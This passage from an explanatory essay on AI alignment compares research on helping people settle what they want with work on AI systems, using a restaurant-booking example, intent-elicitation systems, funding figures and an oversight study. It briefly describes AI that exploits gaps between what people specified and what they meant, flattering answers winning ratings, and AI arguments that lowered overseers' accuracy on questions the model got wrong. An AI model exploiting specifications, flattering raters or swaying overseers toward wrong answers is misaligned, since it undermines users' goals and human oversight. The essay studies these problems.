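How much the order matters also depends on what alignment turns out to be like. In a 2025 talk that Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving described two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", capable AI finds and exploits any difference between what people specified and what they meant, so a small weakness can be fatal. In "Basinland", training that starts out roughly right tends to pull an AI towards good behaviour, so several partial solutions can add up. Irving says nobody knows which world we are in. In Adversaria, it would be reckless to neglect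 the AI side, even if it caused only a small part of today's everyday losses. Basinland would leave more room to work on what people want. Irving recommends somewhat favouring research that would be useful in either world.

### Helping people settle what they want

How far research can shrink the human-side gap depends partly on which step holds people back. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models a person giving feedback as a channel with two stages: they reach a judgement about what they want, then put it into words or ratings. Each stage can carry only so much information, so the one with less capacity limits how much gets through. If the manager can settle two details a minute and type out ten, a tool that let her type twenty wouldn't help.

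The paper's model assumes that, in many cases, working out what they want limits people more than communicating it does. Nobody has tested this assumption on ordinary requests. If it holds, teaching people to write better prompts will help them less than helping them decide what they want.

*How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, suggests a different response to each kind of missing detail:

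| The missing detail | Example from the leaving dinner | What the AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Any reasonable choice would satisfy her | Which table in the room | Pick one and let her change it |
| She has an answer but hasn't given it | The limit of £35 a head | Ask her, or suggest a figure for her to confirm |
| She has no answer yet but would care about the result | How noisy the room is | Show her some alternatives |

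An AI that treats every missing detail alike will waste the manager's time on tables or guess at something she cares about. The review also gives the example of a parent who knows exactly when a toddler is "getting into mischief" but can't define it for a camera system. The system, Gensors, lets the parent supply example pictures instead.

*How Systems Treat Intent* found three main approaches to details that people haven't settled. Some systems hold an open-ended conversation. CASEbot, for example, helps someone turn a vague health worry into a precise experiment they can run on themselves. Others produce candidates for the user to choose from. StoryEnsemble generates imagined users, problems and solutions for a designer, and each choice affects what it offers next. A third group guides exploration by responding to what the user does as well as what they say. ImaginationVellum generates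 new pictures along the path of a designer's sketch, so the designer can find an idea while drawing.

The review classifies these designs but doesn't compare how well they work. The best direct evidence is the small *DiscoverLLM* trial, in which the trained model did barely better than the untrained one. The review also found that systems hardly ever distinguish a tentative preference from a firm decision, and rarely record which ideas came from the user and which from the AI. If the manager says "maybe Italian?" and the agent treats it as an order, she could end up with a restaurant that neither of them really chose. Recording where each idea came from should be easy compared with most alignment research.

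A large test of human and AI judgement suggests that showing people alternatives can also go wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people answered questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. All 3,957 questions had known answers. The most common answer in groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. But on 12.7% of all questions, the group was right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

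Nobody found a good way to get that improvement. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for deciding when to trust the person and when to trust the model, based on signs such as how confident each was. Across 260 set-ups, even the rule that turned out best in each scored 0.3 points lower on average than the person or the model alone, whichever did better.

They also tried giving people help from the AI before they answered. In one version, people saw up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument for it. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but on the questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When the AI's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a set of questions about deception and 16% in a set about values and alignment, both worse than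 picking at random.

Different people answered with and without the AI's help, and the comparison wasn't a randomised trial, so other factors may explain part of the difference. The effect also varied, and on questions about bias and fairness AI help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Still, the results are a warning for any assistant that shows people options to help them decide. These people didn't know which answer the AI preferred, yet its arguments seem to have convinced them. Someone who hasn't settled on what they want has even less basis for resisting a convincing argument, and without a correct answer to compare with, nobody would notice the mistake.

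People can also help each other. Irving and Askell suggest having several judges discuss a question, or using the Delphi technique, a structured way for a group to give and then revise its answers. They cite a study in which pairs of people who disagreed about how to label a text produced better labels after discussing it. A simple majority vote helps only if people are right more often than not. If eleven people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 75% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

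A discussion would help with the leaving dinner in a more ordinary way. The manager hadn't thought about trains, but the two guests who have to catch them certainly had, and one message to the group would have revealed the problem. Groups are less obviously useful for settling what one person wants, because that person may just go along with the others.

Another approach is to give people more time. AISI asks whether this would improve training, given that slower raters produce fewer ratings. In the earlier example of the flawed business plan, it clearly would, because quick ratings favoured the flattering answer however many the developers collected. But people shouldn't think for longer about every choice. AISI cites research suggesting that it is best to decide quickly when a choice is very easy or so hard that more thought won't help. An assistant could therefore save the manager's attention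 for differences she would notice on the night.

An AI can also act in ways that people can undo. Irving and Askell think that an AI facing real uncertainty about what people want can usually fall back on doing nothing while people deliberate or gather more information. This isn't always possible. In their example, a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other. Waiting can also mean losing an option, since the restaurant may fill up while the manager thinks.

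A reversible action avoids some of that cost. In the flight example, the evening flight was the best choice without asking about Friday, worth 70 points on average. Suppose the agent books it on a changeable ticket, which costs the traveller the equivalent of 3 points extra. If she has Friday off, she sees the booking and switches to the morning flight. The average rises to 82 points, or 79 after the extra cost. She might also notice that the flight lands after the last train, which neither she nor the agent had considered.

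This makes reversible actions attractive to someone who doesn't know which gap is larger, because they limit the damage both when people haven't settled what they want and when the AI misreads them. But they help only if the person notices the problem while there is still time to fix it, and the families who gave up their children's free afternoons for maths lessons didn't notice until ten years later.

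### Who is already working on what

The remaining part of the rule is how much effort each side already gets. No reliable figures seem to exist for how alignment funding or papers divide between the human side and the AI side. The available totals use other categories:

- *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) counts more than 1,500 papers with alignment-related keywords in 2024.
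- According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic organisation, gave $34 million to AI work in 2025, or 86% of its funding.
- AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports a total of £27 million from governments, companies and charities. More than 800 applicants competed for the first 60 grants, in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

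The closest thing to a measurement is Smart and colleagues' review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers never defined values and 82% used people's preferences as a substitute. About 53% treated values as fixed, though the reviewers agreed with each other on that question only about half the time. They also describe a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which researchers replace human raters with AI models because people are slow, expensive and unreliable.

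This suggests that even research on human values pays little attention to how people come to have them. It doesn't show what share of alignment research concerns the human side. Smart and colleagues began with four well-known papers, most of them about training on human feedback, and chose from later papers that cited them, so they would probably have missed a psychologist's study of how people form preferences.

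Effort on the human side could be low either because few people have tried, in which case early gains may be large, or because the work is hard. At a workshop described in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026), participants most often named a lack of theory about how people and AI interact as an obstacle, which fits either explanation. According to Irving's talk, all alignment research adds up to only a few thousand person-years, mostly spent on a handful of approaches. If so, both sides are short of researchers, and funders could expand one without taking people from the other.

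Researchers also cannot count on the funding continuing. AISI's *The Alignment Project* says another programme like the £27 million one is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

The list of grants is public, so someone could sort the projects to get a first estimate of the split. Some would be awkward to sort. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two of the projects, both involving Professor Benjamin Van Roy. One will model mathematically how training can produce a dangerously misaligned AI, and the other will study what data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.
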